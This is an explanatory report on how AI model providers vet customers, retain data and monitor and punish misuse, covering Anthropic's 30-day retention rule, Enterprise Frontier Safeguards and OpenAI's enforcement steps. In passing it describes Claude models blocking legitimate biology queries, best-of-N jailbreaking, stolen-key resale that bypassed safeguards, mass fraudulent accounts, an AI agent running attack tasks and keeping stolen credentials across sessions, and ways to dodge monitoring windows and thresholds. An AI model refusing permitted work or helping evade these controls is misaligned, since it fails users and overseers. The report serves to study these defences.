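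Biology programmes work in a similar way. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity, proof of affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The customer may use the programme only for the activities in its approved application. It must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, have a named person who monitors for insider threats, and cover third-party claims arising from use of its access in breach of the terms. These duties address the risk that a laboratory passes the identity check but employs someone who means harm.

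Eligible business customers and US university laboratories must also apply to use GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised life sciences model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. At Anthropic, admission can determine which safeguards apply to a researcher, even when the underlying model is the same. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model under different safeguards, with looser biology limits available through an invitation-only Life Sciences Verification Program. In August 2026, Claude Fable models blocked professional biology and drug development queries, so most biologists had to use the less capable Opus models. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the first participants had joined an access programme Anthropic was developing with the US government.

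### Cloud platforms, resellers and routers

When a customer buys Claude through Amazon or Google, the cloud platform's checks largely replace Anthropic's. For the cyber programme, however, the customer must open an account with Anthropic, prove that it controls the cloud account and apply to Anthropic directly. Users of other companies' platforms built on Claude can apply through an enrolment link from the platform.

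This works only if the platform supports the oversight Anthropic wants. The programme normally requires human review of automated safety flags, which Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet allow, so for now Anthropic offers the programme on Bedrock only to organisations it has exempted from its data retention rules.

Routers like OpenRouter, one of Khan Academy's suppliers, add another layer by giving a developer one account and one API key for models from many companies. A developer that uses Vercel's AI Gateway, for example, sends requests with a Vercel key rather than an OpenAI key. OpenAI may therefore never have vetted that developer at sign-up, let alone its users.

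The gateway can pass on limited information about those users. If the developer attaches a safety identifier, a code that distinguishes end users without naming them, the gateway forwards it to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. It does so even when a cloud platform such as Azure or Bedrock hosts the model, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*. If one model fails and the gateway switches to another, the code goes with the request.

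The developer chooses whether to send the code. It has good reason to, because the provider can then act against one user instead of all the developer's traffic. But a developer that doesn't care about abuse, or never reads that part of the manual, may not send it. Even with the code, the provider learns only that two requests came from the same user, not whether anyone checked who that user is.

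### Proposals to make checks compulsory

Banks must verify their customers under "know your customer" rules, which governments introduced to fight money laundering and terrorist financing. Several proposals would bring such rules to AI, though most target companies that rent out computing power rather than those that sell access to models.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the most detailed identity-check rule in January 2024, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would require US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, collecting details such as names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. For a corporate customer, they would also have to identify the person who owns or controls it. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have to run the same checks, so a duty that providers can pass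 on to resellers by contract would become a legal requirement. The rule would also require cloud companies to report transactions in which a foreign customer might train a large AI model useful for cyberattacks.

The identification rule probably would not cover ordinary model access. VOVE ID argues that it could cover AI gateways and companies that sell models through an API, but the definition it cites covers services that supply basic computing resources on which customers can run software of their choice. A tutoring company that sends a question to a model and receives an answer is not running its own software on the provider's machines. Services in which the model can also run code for the customer are harder to classify. Even if read broadly, the rule would not cover a fraudster who is a US customer.

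The rule was still only a proposal in May 2026, according to VOVE ID. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, had also listed it as a proposal in March 2025, in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. VOVE ID expects the central requirements to survive because executive orders mandate them, which is too confident, since a president can revoke an executive order. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 order behind the reports on AI training, but not the order behind the identity checks, which dates from the end of his first term.

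The proposal drew heavy criticism. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the goal of stopping foreign attackers but argued that the rule would be ineffective, create new privacy risks and make US cloud companies less competitive. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, also objected on privacy grounds and warned of harm to national security. Other companies complained of cost and paperwork, and some predicted that honest AI developers would move to foreign cloud companies to avoid the checks, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. The rule's breadth added to the worry, as it would extend to proxy and domain name services. It would also carry civil and criminal penalties, according to Fenwick's *Commerce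 Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*.

Many of these critics would have had to pay for the checks, but their privacy concerns may still be valid. Each company that collects passports creates another set of records that thieves may want, so a chain with three intermediaries could create three sets.

Supporters see identification as the basis for other controls. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advised the bureau in its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* to proceed only with the identity checks for now and to keep them from becoming a costly burden. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes much further, proposing that cloud companies log computing use by verified identity and refuse unverified customers the amounts needed to train the most advanced models. That could help a government find or stop a large training run,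 but it would do little about phishing emails, which take hardly any computing power to generate.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that regulation can burden smaller companies disproportionately. Their paper is about developers who modify models, but the same argument applies here. Much of the cost of a compliance programme is fixed, so a start-up with 20 customers pays far more per customer than a cloud company with millions. If the law also required developers to check their end users' identities, the tutoring company would have to collect identity documents from children before tutoring them.

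Providers can limit the burden of identity checks by screening only the heaviest users. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Nvidia's safety framework lists identity screening for users with high output needs. This approach spares most small developers but misses low-volume abuse and anyone who spreads requests across many accounts.

Lawmakers have not settled on which party to regulate. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have put duties on companies that supply computing power. California's later SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on model developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Congress, would instead make chatbot users prove their age, which in practice means identity checks for adults too. IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* reported privacy objections and the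 lack of a clear way to challenge a mistaken result. The bill is meant to protect children, and a model provider could not tell from a user's age whether that user was a fraudster.

US licensing conditions for exports of advanced AI chips to China already include identity checks, according to VOVE ID. The checks that OpenAI and Anthropic apply to their API customers are still largely voluntary.

### Unofficial sellers and mass accounts

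Anthropic permits authorised resellers but bans unauthorised resale and proxying, including services that route other people's requests through personal subscriptions. An unofficial seller may do much the same technical job as a legitimate router, but the model provider has not agreed to the arrangement and may not know the buyers exist.

Demand for these services comes partly from people the model providers won't serve. In February 2026 Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It alleged that they trained their own models on the answers and that proxy services had helped them get access. It said one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. These are Anthropic's figures about its competitors, but they suggest that checking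 accounts individually achieves little when someone can open thousands. Anthropic said it had banned accounts and strengthened its verification.

The US government treated the copying of American models as a security matter. The Framework (2026), a newsletter on AI policy, reported that in April 2026 the government promised to work with AI companies to detect copying campaigns, build defences and punish those responsible.

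People who buy from unofficial sellers also risk getting a different model from the one advertised. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of "shadow APIs" that claim to resell well-known models, identified 17 such services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested three of them in detail. In about 46% of the tests to identify the underlying model, the result did not match the advertised model. Three services are a small sample, and the audit does not measure the size of the market. But the papers show that customers are not all criminals, since some are researchers who can't pay for, or officially obtain, the model they want.

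### Stolen credentials

A thief can also use an account that has already passed every check. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* describes criminals who take over a customer's Amazon cloud credentials, use them to reach models on Bedrock and sell that access to others. The customer gets the bill, and the requests appear to the model provider to come from an ordinary, paying business.

The victim is often best placed to notice the unauthorised use, because Amazon records the model requests made in each account and offers a service that flags unusual activity. But that record does not include prompts and answers unless somebody has turned on a separate log. A victim that had not been using AI models in the account may have had no reason to turn it on, and the thief is unlikely to. The victim may then know that somebody used the models but not what the models produced. OpenAI's services agreement makes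 customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, so an OpenAI customer in this position could also face a claim for conduct it never knew about.

Providers can make stolen credentials less useful. Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys even at the lowest level. OpenAI accepts API requests to its GPT-6 Cyber model only from internet addresses the customer has listed in advance. These measures protect the most sensitive access but do not apply to ordinary developers.

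In December 2024, Microsoft sued one such group in Virginia. It alleged that the foreign-based group had used customers' stolen API keys to enter its Azure OpenAI service, bypassed the safeguards and resold the access. Buyers used it to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation, and Microsoft revoked the group's access. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

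Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139 and divides its members into people who built the tools, people who adapted and supplied them, and people who used them to make images. The group had thus built its own supply chain behind customers Microsoft had properly admitted.

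## What the model provider can see

A model provider can use a valid API key to identify which account to bill. It doesn't know who typed the request or, if someone has stolen the key, whether the account's owner knows about the theft. It has to get most of its evidence from the requests themselves.

In the phishing example, the user asks the marketing app for a bank email. The app's server adds the developer's instructions, which might be to sound friendly and stay under 150 words, and sends the combined text to the model provider.

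### What a request contains

The sample request in OpenAI's *Safety best practices* contains an API key, a model name, the user's message, a limit on the length of the answer, and an optional safety identifier. Requests from real apps usually also include the developer's instructions and the earlier part of the conversation. The provider can see when a request arrived and the IP address it came from, but that address normally belongs to the app's server, not the user's device.

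The marketing company knows much more, including the name and email address the user gave at sign-up, their payment method, and any complaints about them. None of this reaches the model provider unless the company sends it. The provider also can't see the app's screen, so it doesn't know whether the app showed the model's answer unchanged, filtered it or discarded it. It also can't tell whether the user deleted the email or sent it to 5,000 people. This gap is serious because a phishing email does no harm until somebody sends it.

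The developer's instructions can give useful context. A request for a fake bank email is less alarming if the instructions describe a training service for bank staff. But the provider generally can't check whether that description is true.

### Safety identifiers

Without some way to tell users apart, a model provider may see an app with 10,000 users as one busy customer. OpenAI therefore recommends that developers attach a safety identifier to each request. This is a code the developer makes by hashing a username or email address, which means running it through a function whose output is hard to reverse. Each user's code stays the same, so OpenAI can group that person's requests. If OpenAI finds a problem, it can give the code to the developer, who can look up the account. For visitors who haven't logged in, the developer can send a code for the session. Without these codes, a whole organisation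 can temporarily lose access to certain models because of suspicious activity, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*.

The codes identify users only as reliably as the app's account system does. A banned user who signs up with a new email address gets a new code, and a guest may get a new one with every visit. A dishonest developer could also send a different code with each request, making one heavy user look like thousands of light ones.

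Hashing also doesn't fully hide an email address, since anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for matches. A developer can prevent this by mixing a secret value into each address before hashing it, but OpenAI's advice mentions only the hashing. The secret value makes detection harder, because two apps that use different secrets will send unrelated codes for the same person.

### Why one request is often not enough

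A company that trains bank staff to spot phishing needs realistic phishing emails. A criminal can ask for the same email in the same words. This problem arises throughout security work, and OpenAI warns developers that its cybersecurity checks sometimes flag legitimate research and defence.

The rarity of abuse makes this worse. Suppose an app sends a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others would flag 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged requests would be harmful. Blocking them all would frustrate thousands of honest users. A reviewer who could see each user's earlier requests could distinguish someone who has spent a month advertising shoes from someone who has written nothing but bank emails.

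Some attacks involve no suspicious request. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Somebody might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each question is normal for a systems administrator, but together they may be preparation for a break-in.

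Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a different example, "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts would be about 95%. Attackers can also divide the work among several accounts. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation, documented by Anthropic in September, that targeted roughly 50 organisations. In that operation, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

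A provider can sometimes notice such patterns without keeping the text. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety filters so that it can enforce its usage policy. It could therefore notice if one account set off a filter 300 times in an hour, and best-of-N attacks may often show up this way. Houze's example is harder to detect, because a filter may have passed every question. Once the provider has deleted the text, it can't go back and reread the questions. The case for storing text is therefore strongest for attacks whose individual steps look innocent.

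### Four ways to run a model

What a provider can see also depends on where the model runs and what the contract allows it to keep.

| Setting | Does the text reach the model provider? | What remains afterwards | Who can read the text later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API | Yes | Requests and answers, usually for a limited period | Approved staff at the model provider |
| Direct API with zero data retention | Yes, during processing | Safety filter results, but normally no text | Normally nobody |
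| Model on a cloud platform | Usually not | Depends on the platform's rules for that model | Staff of the cloud platform, for some models |
| Isolated network | No | Whatever the network's owner keeps | People the owner authorises |

Zero data retention has exceptions. Anthropic may still store text when it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report such material. For customers with zero data retention who use its cybersecurity models, OpenAI can stop individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through an answer, in addition to the access limits that apply to other customers.

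Amazon sells Claude in two ways, so the cloud row can confuse customers. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon runs the service and keeps any stored text. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles stored text as it does for direct customers. Anthropic says that stored text from Google's cloud platform stays with Google. For Microsoft's platform, Foundry, Anthropic says only that customers set retention separately for each Azure subscription, and that those with zero data retention need another subscription to use Anthropic's most capable models.

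Servers on an isolated network, such as the classified US government networks on which Claude has run, have no connection to the outside. The provider can train the model to refuse certain requests and supply filters with it, but won't learn that a user has bypassed these safeguards unless the network's owner reports it. Government cloud services are not necessarily isolated. For example, AWS (2026) offers Claude Fable 5.1 through Bedrock in its US government cloud, and Anthropic's retention rules for that model apply wherever Bedrock offers it.

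### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these models as substantially more capable than earlier generations and posing a higher risk if misused. The first two were Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for approved partners. The list now also includes versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both. By default, every platform that offers a Covered Model must store requests and answers for at least 30 days.

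The rule made no difference to consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. It affected organisations that had arranged for their data not to be kept, and these often had the most sensitive material. Anthropic tried to reassure them by restricting access. Its staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

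Anthropic automatically deletes material after 30 days, unless it has been flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic can keep flagged material for up to two years under its general policy, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

The change was greater for Bedrock customers. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) explains that Amazon had kept requests to earlier models within its own systems, so model providers never saw them. To use Fable 5, customers had to choose a setting called "provider_data_share", which let Amazon send their requests and the model's answers to Anthropic for 30 days and allowed human review. AWS warned in its launch announcement that the data would leave its "data and security boundary".

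### Customers object

Chris Farris, a security researcher, argued in Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* that Amazon had given up its position as a neutral party between customers and model providers. Many companies had chosen Bedrock because their lawyers and security teams had approved only Amazon to hold their data. With Fable 5, those companies had to add Anthropic to their lists of data suppliers, amend contracts and reconsider their legal grounds for sharing personal data.

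Health companies had a more specific problem, because US health privacy law requires a special contract with any supplier that handles patient records. One person quoted by InfoQ had such a contract with Amazon and asked whether Anthropic would sign one too. A user in Germany called the rule a deal breaker. Farris also worried that US authorities could demand European customers' data from Anthropic under the CLOUD Act, which covers data American companies store abroad. This objection seems weaker, since Amazon is also American, though adding Anthropic did give the authorities a second company to ask.

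The way Amazon introduced the setting drew the harshest criticism. Amazon gave security teams no advance notice. It provided a way to block data sharing across a whole organisation, but put the instructions deep in its documentation. Changes to the setting also appeared in a different log from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a company's existing alerts could miss an employee turning it on.

Some critics seem to have confused safety review with training. Anthropic has said that it does not train models on business customers' data without explicit permission, and one commenter quoted by InfoQ also distinguished the two. But a lawyer who has promised to keep a client's documents confidential may be unable to let Anthropic's staff read them for any purpose.

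The argument paused briefly on 12 June, when Anthropic asked Amazon to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users, citing an unrelated US government export control directive. Amazon later restored Fable 5. Some customers avoided Fable 5 because of the retention rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on the model because it did not want to expose the questions, according to DeepLearning.AI's article.

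In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It still considered the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

### OpenAI keeps zero data retention

On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero data retention for its most advanced models. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related requests.

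The text can stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store it on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In either case, automated software examines the text. If the software finds a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but none of the text, and uses this to decide whether to act. The customer gets the full alert, investigates it using its own records, and can share material with OpenAI to appeal.

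OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to start a wider rollout and publish a technical paper in September. The system is for eligible business and API customers, so it doesn't cover people with ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own alternative on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The plan had leaked to Bloomberg the day after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic had developed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks, and with Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

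Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a company can store its requests and the model's answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems examine a moving window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or activity that suggests stolen credentials. Alerts go to the customer, whose staff investigate, so Anthropic's employees do not need to read anything.

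Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company for storing and moving the data. They also have to pay people to deal with the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A small marketing company may not already have a security team for this, as a large bank does.

Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. When the system detects a risk, it creates a "Safety Case" that the customer can retrieve from its cloud storage or through an API. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the customer's team has to look up the flagged conversations in its own records. The team then reports back to Anthropic.

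The beta works on Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. Pogorelec reports that on Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. Anthropic has therefore handed over much of the detection as well as the storage.

Anthropic also offers eligible customers temporary zero data retention on its Fable models while they wait for EFS. The offer covers a company's own internal applications, though some products built on Claude can extend it to eligible business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic. The marketing company's app serves outsiders, so the company could not assume it qualifies. Customers who don't qualify can use Fable under the standard 30-day rule.

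EFS also fits the term "zero data retention" only loosely. Anthropic and the cloud companies keep no copies after the transfer, but the text remains in the customer's account, where someone who breaks in could find it.

### Amazon Bedrock's current rules

In June, AWS required users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it share their requests with Anthropic. This was the part of the arrangement that upset customers most, and Amazon has since reversed it. By 1 September, when Fable 5.1 came out, Amazon had introduced a setting called "aws_review", under which it stores the text and its own staff may review it. According to the current version of AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon does not share customers' requests with any model provider.

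The rules now differ by model. AWS's main documentation covers the Claude models in the table, and the European edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives the rule for OpenAI's models.

| Model on Bedrock | What Amazon stores | Possible review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All requests and answers, for up to 30 days | Automated checks and Amazon staff |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No requests or answers | None after processing |
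| OpenAI's closed models | Flagged requests and answers, for up to 30 days | Automated checks |

The two AWS documents differ on how much Fable text Amazon's staff may read. The main one allows human review of any request, while the European one limits it to requests that an automated filter has flagged. A cautious customer should probably assume that staff may read any request. The European page also exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from its rule for OpenAI models. Amazon may also store images it suspects show child sexual abuse, whichever model the customer uses.

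Customers who require zero data retention can set their accounts to refuse storage, and Bedrock then blocks requests to models that require it. They must do this separately for each region. Setting an account to "aws_review" does not make Amazon store requests to Opus 4.8, since each model has its own minimum retention requirement. In June, the documentation said Amazon retained Opus 4.8 data but did not share it. It now says Amazon retains none. The earlier wording may have been a mistake, because Amazon also says it made no change for older Claude models.

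Accounts that agreed to data sharing in June can keep that setting and still use Fable. Amazon treats the setting as permission for its own review and does not currently send the data to Anthropic, but it recommends "aws_review" as the more accurate choice. Switching to "aws_review" also withdraws a permission that Amazon might use if its policy changed again.

Amazon gives EFS-eligible customers zero data retention for internal use of Fable 5 and 5.1 through 31 December 2026. After that date, according to the European page, Amazon will store all their traffic for up to 30 days. EFS is meant to let customers keep those records in their own storage and under their own keys.

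These changes mean customers don't have to trust Anthropic with their data, but they also move Anthropic further from the people who might break its usage policy. Where Amazon and Google run the model themselves, Anthropic now depends on them to find violations in the stored text. Amazon can ask a customer about suspected abuse and suspend the customer if it doesn't reply.

### Privacy against detection

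Stored conversations can reach people the customer never expected. In the *New York Times* copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had none of their data to preserve. DeepLearning.AI's article notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether a court could demand logs on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company.

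Private Safety Processing and EFS reduce some of this risk, but the provider's software can still read the text. According to the same article, software has to decrypt a conversation before it can check it, so "our employees can't see it" doesn't mean "our systems can't see it". A customer has to trust that the software looks only for serious misuse and reports only what the company promised. At the time of the article, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or its exact criteria for calling something unsafe.

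Anthropic has given good reasons to think that detecting some attacks requires stored text, but little public evidence of how many. Its September announcement gives no figures for attacks that it caught only because of the 30-day rule. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic argued for a "meaningful period" of storage without explaining why the period should be 30 days. Anthropic also did not say how long the EFS monitoring window lasts. If it lasts a week, an attacker could wait eight days between steps so that no two fall within the same window.

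EFS still looks like a reasonable compromise for a bank. The bank keeps control of its clients' data, and software can still connect suspicious questions asked days apart. The June rule offered the same kind of detection with much less privacy. EFS changes very little for a swindler who has opened ten accounts with stolen cards, because Anthropic decides which customers are eligible and can keep the standard rule for everyone else.

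The compromise works less well for attacks that span several companies. Suppose a criminal steals keys from five banks and uses each one for a fifth of an operation. Each bank stores its own records and receives only its own alerts. Unless Anthropic, a cloud company or the banks compare the alerts, nobody may realise they are connected. Anthropic says EFS can find patterns across accounts, but has not explained whether this includes accounts of different customers.

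### When customers investigate themselves

Alerting the customer makes sense when the customer is the victim. If a thief is using a bank's API key, the bank can check which employee had the key, whether that person was at work, and which computer sent the requests. Alerting the customer also makes sense when an AI agent has started breaking into the customer's internal databases without anyone asking it to.

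The incentives are worse if the customer profits from the misuse. If the marketing company were running the phishing scheme itself, an alert would mainly warn it to be more careful. The company could tell Anthropic that the alert was a false alarm, and Anthropic would have no text to check that claim against. Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing eligible customers carefully. Its filters also still check each request as it arrives, and for customers on temporary zero data retention, it has reserved the right to withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse.

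A more common difficulty may be an honest developer with a dishonest user. Suppose the marketing company qualified for EFS and received an alert about the person writing bank emails. It could probably identify the user much faster than Anthropic. But that user may be a good customer, and Anthropic's commercial terms require the company to indemnify Anthropic against claims over its users' violations. If the company reported what it found, it would be admitting that its own checks had failed, and it might help Anthropic prove that the company owes it money.

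OpenAI's design depends less on the developer's honesty, because OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert even if the developer says nothing. If an app produced 50 serious fraud alerts in a month and its developer called them all false alarms, OpenAI would have reason to doubt the developer. It still couldn't read the emails without the developer's consent, so it would have to decide whether to restrict the account based on the alerts alone.

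## How providers punish violations

Model providers punish violations mainly by delaying or blocking requests, whereas card payment networks can fine merchants. A provider can restrict one end user or everyone who uses an application, so a developer can lose the main component of its product because of something a customer typed.

### OpenAI's steps from warning to cut-off

OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, describes how the company handles risky requests to GPT-5 and later models. Software sorts requests by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high-risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the high-risk requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model, including for users who did nothing wrong.

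A developer can reduce this risk by sending safety identifiers, codes that distinguish its users without naming them, so that OpenAI can penalise a single user. If OpenAI suspects a violation, it may hold back the answer while it runs more checks. An innocent user sees a short delay, and a request that fails the checks gets no answer. If OpenAI is highly confident that the user broke the rules, it blocks the identifier, and all later requests with that identifier return an error.

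OpenAI asks developers to stop blocked users from returning under new accounts. The codes that identify users don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so a tutoring app with both text and voice chat has to send a student's code separately for each, or a block may cover only one of them. Even when a developer sends the codes, OpenAI warns that the whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations.

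The guide mentions only one current use of these individual restrictions, against suspicious biological or chemical activity, though OpenAI says its criteria may change. So a developer shouldn't assume that OpenAI will pick out the one user writing phishing emails.

OpenAI can suspend access to its cybersecurity models as soon as suspicious activity passes a threshold, whereas in the GPT-5 process violations can continue for roughly seven days before OpenAI cuts off access. A cybersecurity suspension normally lasts seven days. If the developer sends user identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. If the developer doesn't, the whole organisation may lose access while OpenAI reviews the activity.

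### What the contract allows

OpenAI's services agreement is gentler on end users. Under clause 8.1, OpenAI asks the customer to suspend an offending account before acting itself. If an app runs on servers OpenAI doesn't control, the closest OpenAI can come to closing a user's account is blocking their safety identifier, and its guide doesn't commit it to asking the developer first.

Under clause 8.2, OpenAI may limit or suspend the customer's own access if the law requires it, if the customer violates the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or if OpenAI needs to stop a "Security Emergency". OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to warn the customer first, but can act without warning where reasonably necessary. It must also try to keep the suspension narrow in an emergency, but the clause doesn't require this for ordinary violations.

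When a user breaks a rule, the customer may be in breach only if it "permitted" the violation. OpenAI's automated process doesn't have to determine this, because it responds to risky requests regardless of who is to blame.

Ending the contract takes longer, because OpenAI must give a customer in serious breach written notice and 30 days to fix the problem. If OpenAI terminates the agreement, the rest of the customer's promised spending falls due immediately. A developer that had promised to spend $120,000 and paid $50,000 would owe the other $70,000. OpenAI may also keep abusive content from a suspended or terminated customer, and share information about it where reasonably necessary to protect other people.

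Anthropic can suspend a customer's API access, or use a milder penalty such as withdrawing temporary zero data retention. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon may impose the suspension instead, so the company that wrote the usage policy may not be the one that punishes the violation.

### Why thresholds can hurt large apps

OpenAI hasn't published its thresholds or said whether they depend on the number of risky requests, their share of an organisation's traffic, or their severity. The basis matters to developers because a simple count would penalise a large, mostly lawful app before a small, abusive one.

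In a hypothetical example, a homework app sends a million requests a day, 200 of which break the rules. A scam-writing app sends 150 a day, 90 of which break them. The provider's filter catches every violation but wrongly flags one in 2,000 permitted requests.

| Invented example, per day | Homework app | Scam-writing app |
|---|---|---|
| Total requests | 1,000,000 | 150 |
| Real violations | 200 | 90 |
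| Lawful requests flagged by mistake | About 500 | Probably none |
| Total flagged | About 700 | About 90 |
| Share of traffic flagged | About 0.07% | About 60% |

If the provider warns every organisation with more than 100 flagged requests a day, it warns the homework app but not the scam app. The homework app would get a warning even if none of its users broke a rule, because the filter wrongly flags more than 100 of its requests a day.

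Now suppose that both apps send identifiers and the provider blocks any user with more than 20 flagged requests a day. Four of the homework app's 100,000 users commit all 200 violations, 50 each, so the provider blocks them. The 500 mistakes are spread across so many people that hardly anyone else comes near the limit, though a student with a long project on anthrax might. The scam app's 90 violations come from three users with 30 each, so all three lose access.

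This works only if the scam app's developer is honest and doesn't attach a new code to every request. The provider could instead look at the share of each app's requests that the filter flags, which would immediately expose the scam app. But a dishonest developer could get that share below 1% by using software to send about 9,400 harmless requests a day, which is easy to do. The share is also unreliable for very small apps. If a developer sends two requests while testing a product and the filter flags one, the share is 50%.

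A sensible provider would probably combine these measures and investigate a serious enough request, such as a detailed question about making a biological weapon, even if it occurs only once. Identifiers help most in the common case of an honest developer with a few bad users.

### The FoloToy bear

In November 2025, OpenAI suspended a toymaker whose teddy bear had talked to researchers about sex. The case is useful because the violation, the penalty and some of what followed became public.

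*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of AI toys by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. The group bought four toys but fully tested only three, because one couldn't hold an internet connection. The worst performer was Kumma, a $99 bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but owners could choose another model through a website.

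With GPT-4o, Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, though it sometimes suggested asking an adult. In conversations of up to an hour, it also discussed sexual topics in increasing detail. The researchers had raised the subject, but Kumma introduced new ideas, including role-play between teachers and students and between parents and children. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions. The other two toys mostly deflected or changed the subject, even though one, Curio's Grok, apparently also relied partly on OpenAI. FoloToy's own safeguards may therefore have been much of the problem.

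Kumma also explained how to light a match, but it was running Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, at the time. News reports often did not make this clear. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), for example, included the match instructions in the advice that preceded OpenAI's suspension of the developer. OpenAI would have had no record of a conversation with Mistral's model and no obvious basis for punishing the developer for it under its own usage policy. The sexual conversations gave OpenAI stronger grounds, because it requires developers to protect minors from sexual content.

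PIRG published its findings on 13 November. The next day, PIRG announced that OpenAI had suspended the developer, FoloToy, for violating its policies, according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only the Kumma teddy bear, but then stopped selling all its products and began a safety audit, as Landymore reported in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*.

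The withdrawal was short. Must Share News' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension for giving advice* quotes a LinkedIn statement from 25 November in which FoloToy said it had started to restore sales after a "full week" of review and testing. Malay Mail (2025) reported on 28 November that the bear was on sale again.

### Which model did the bear use afterwards?

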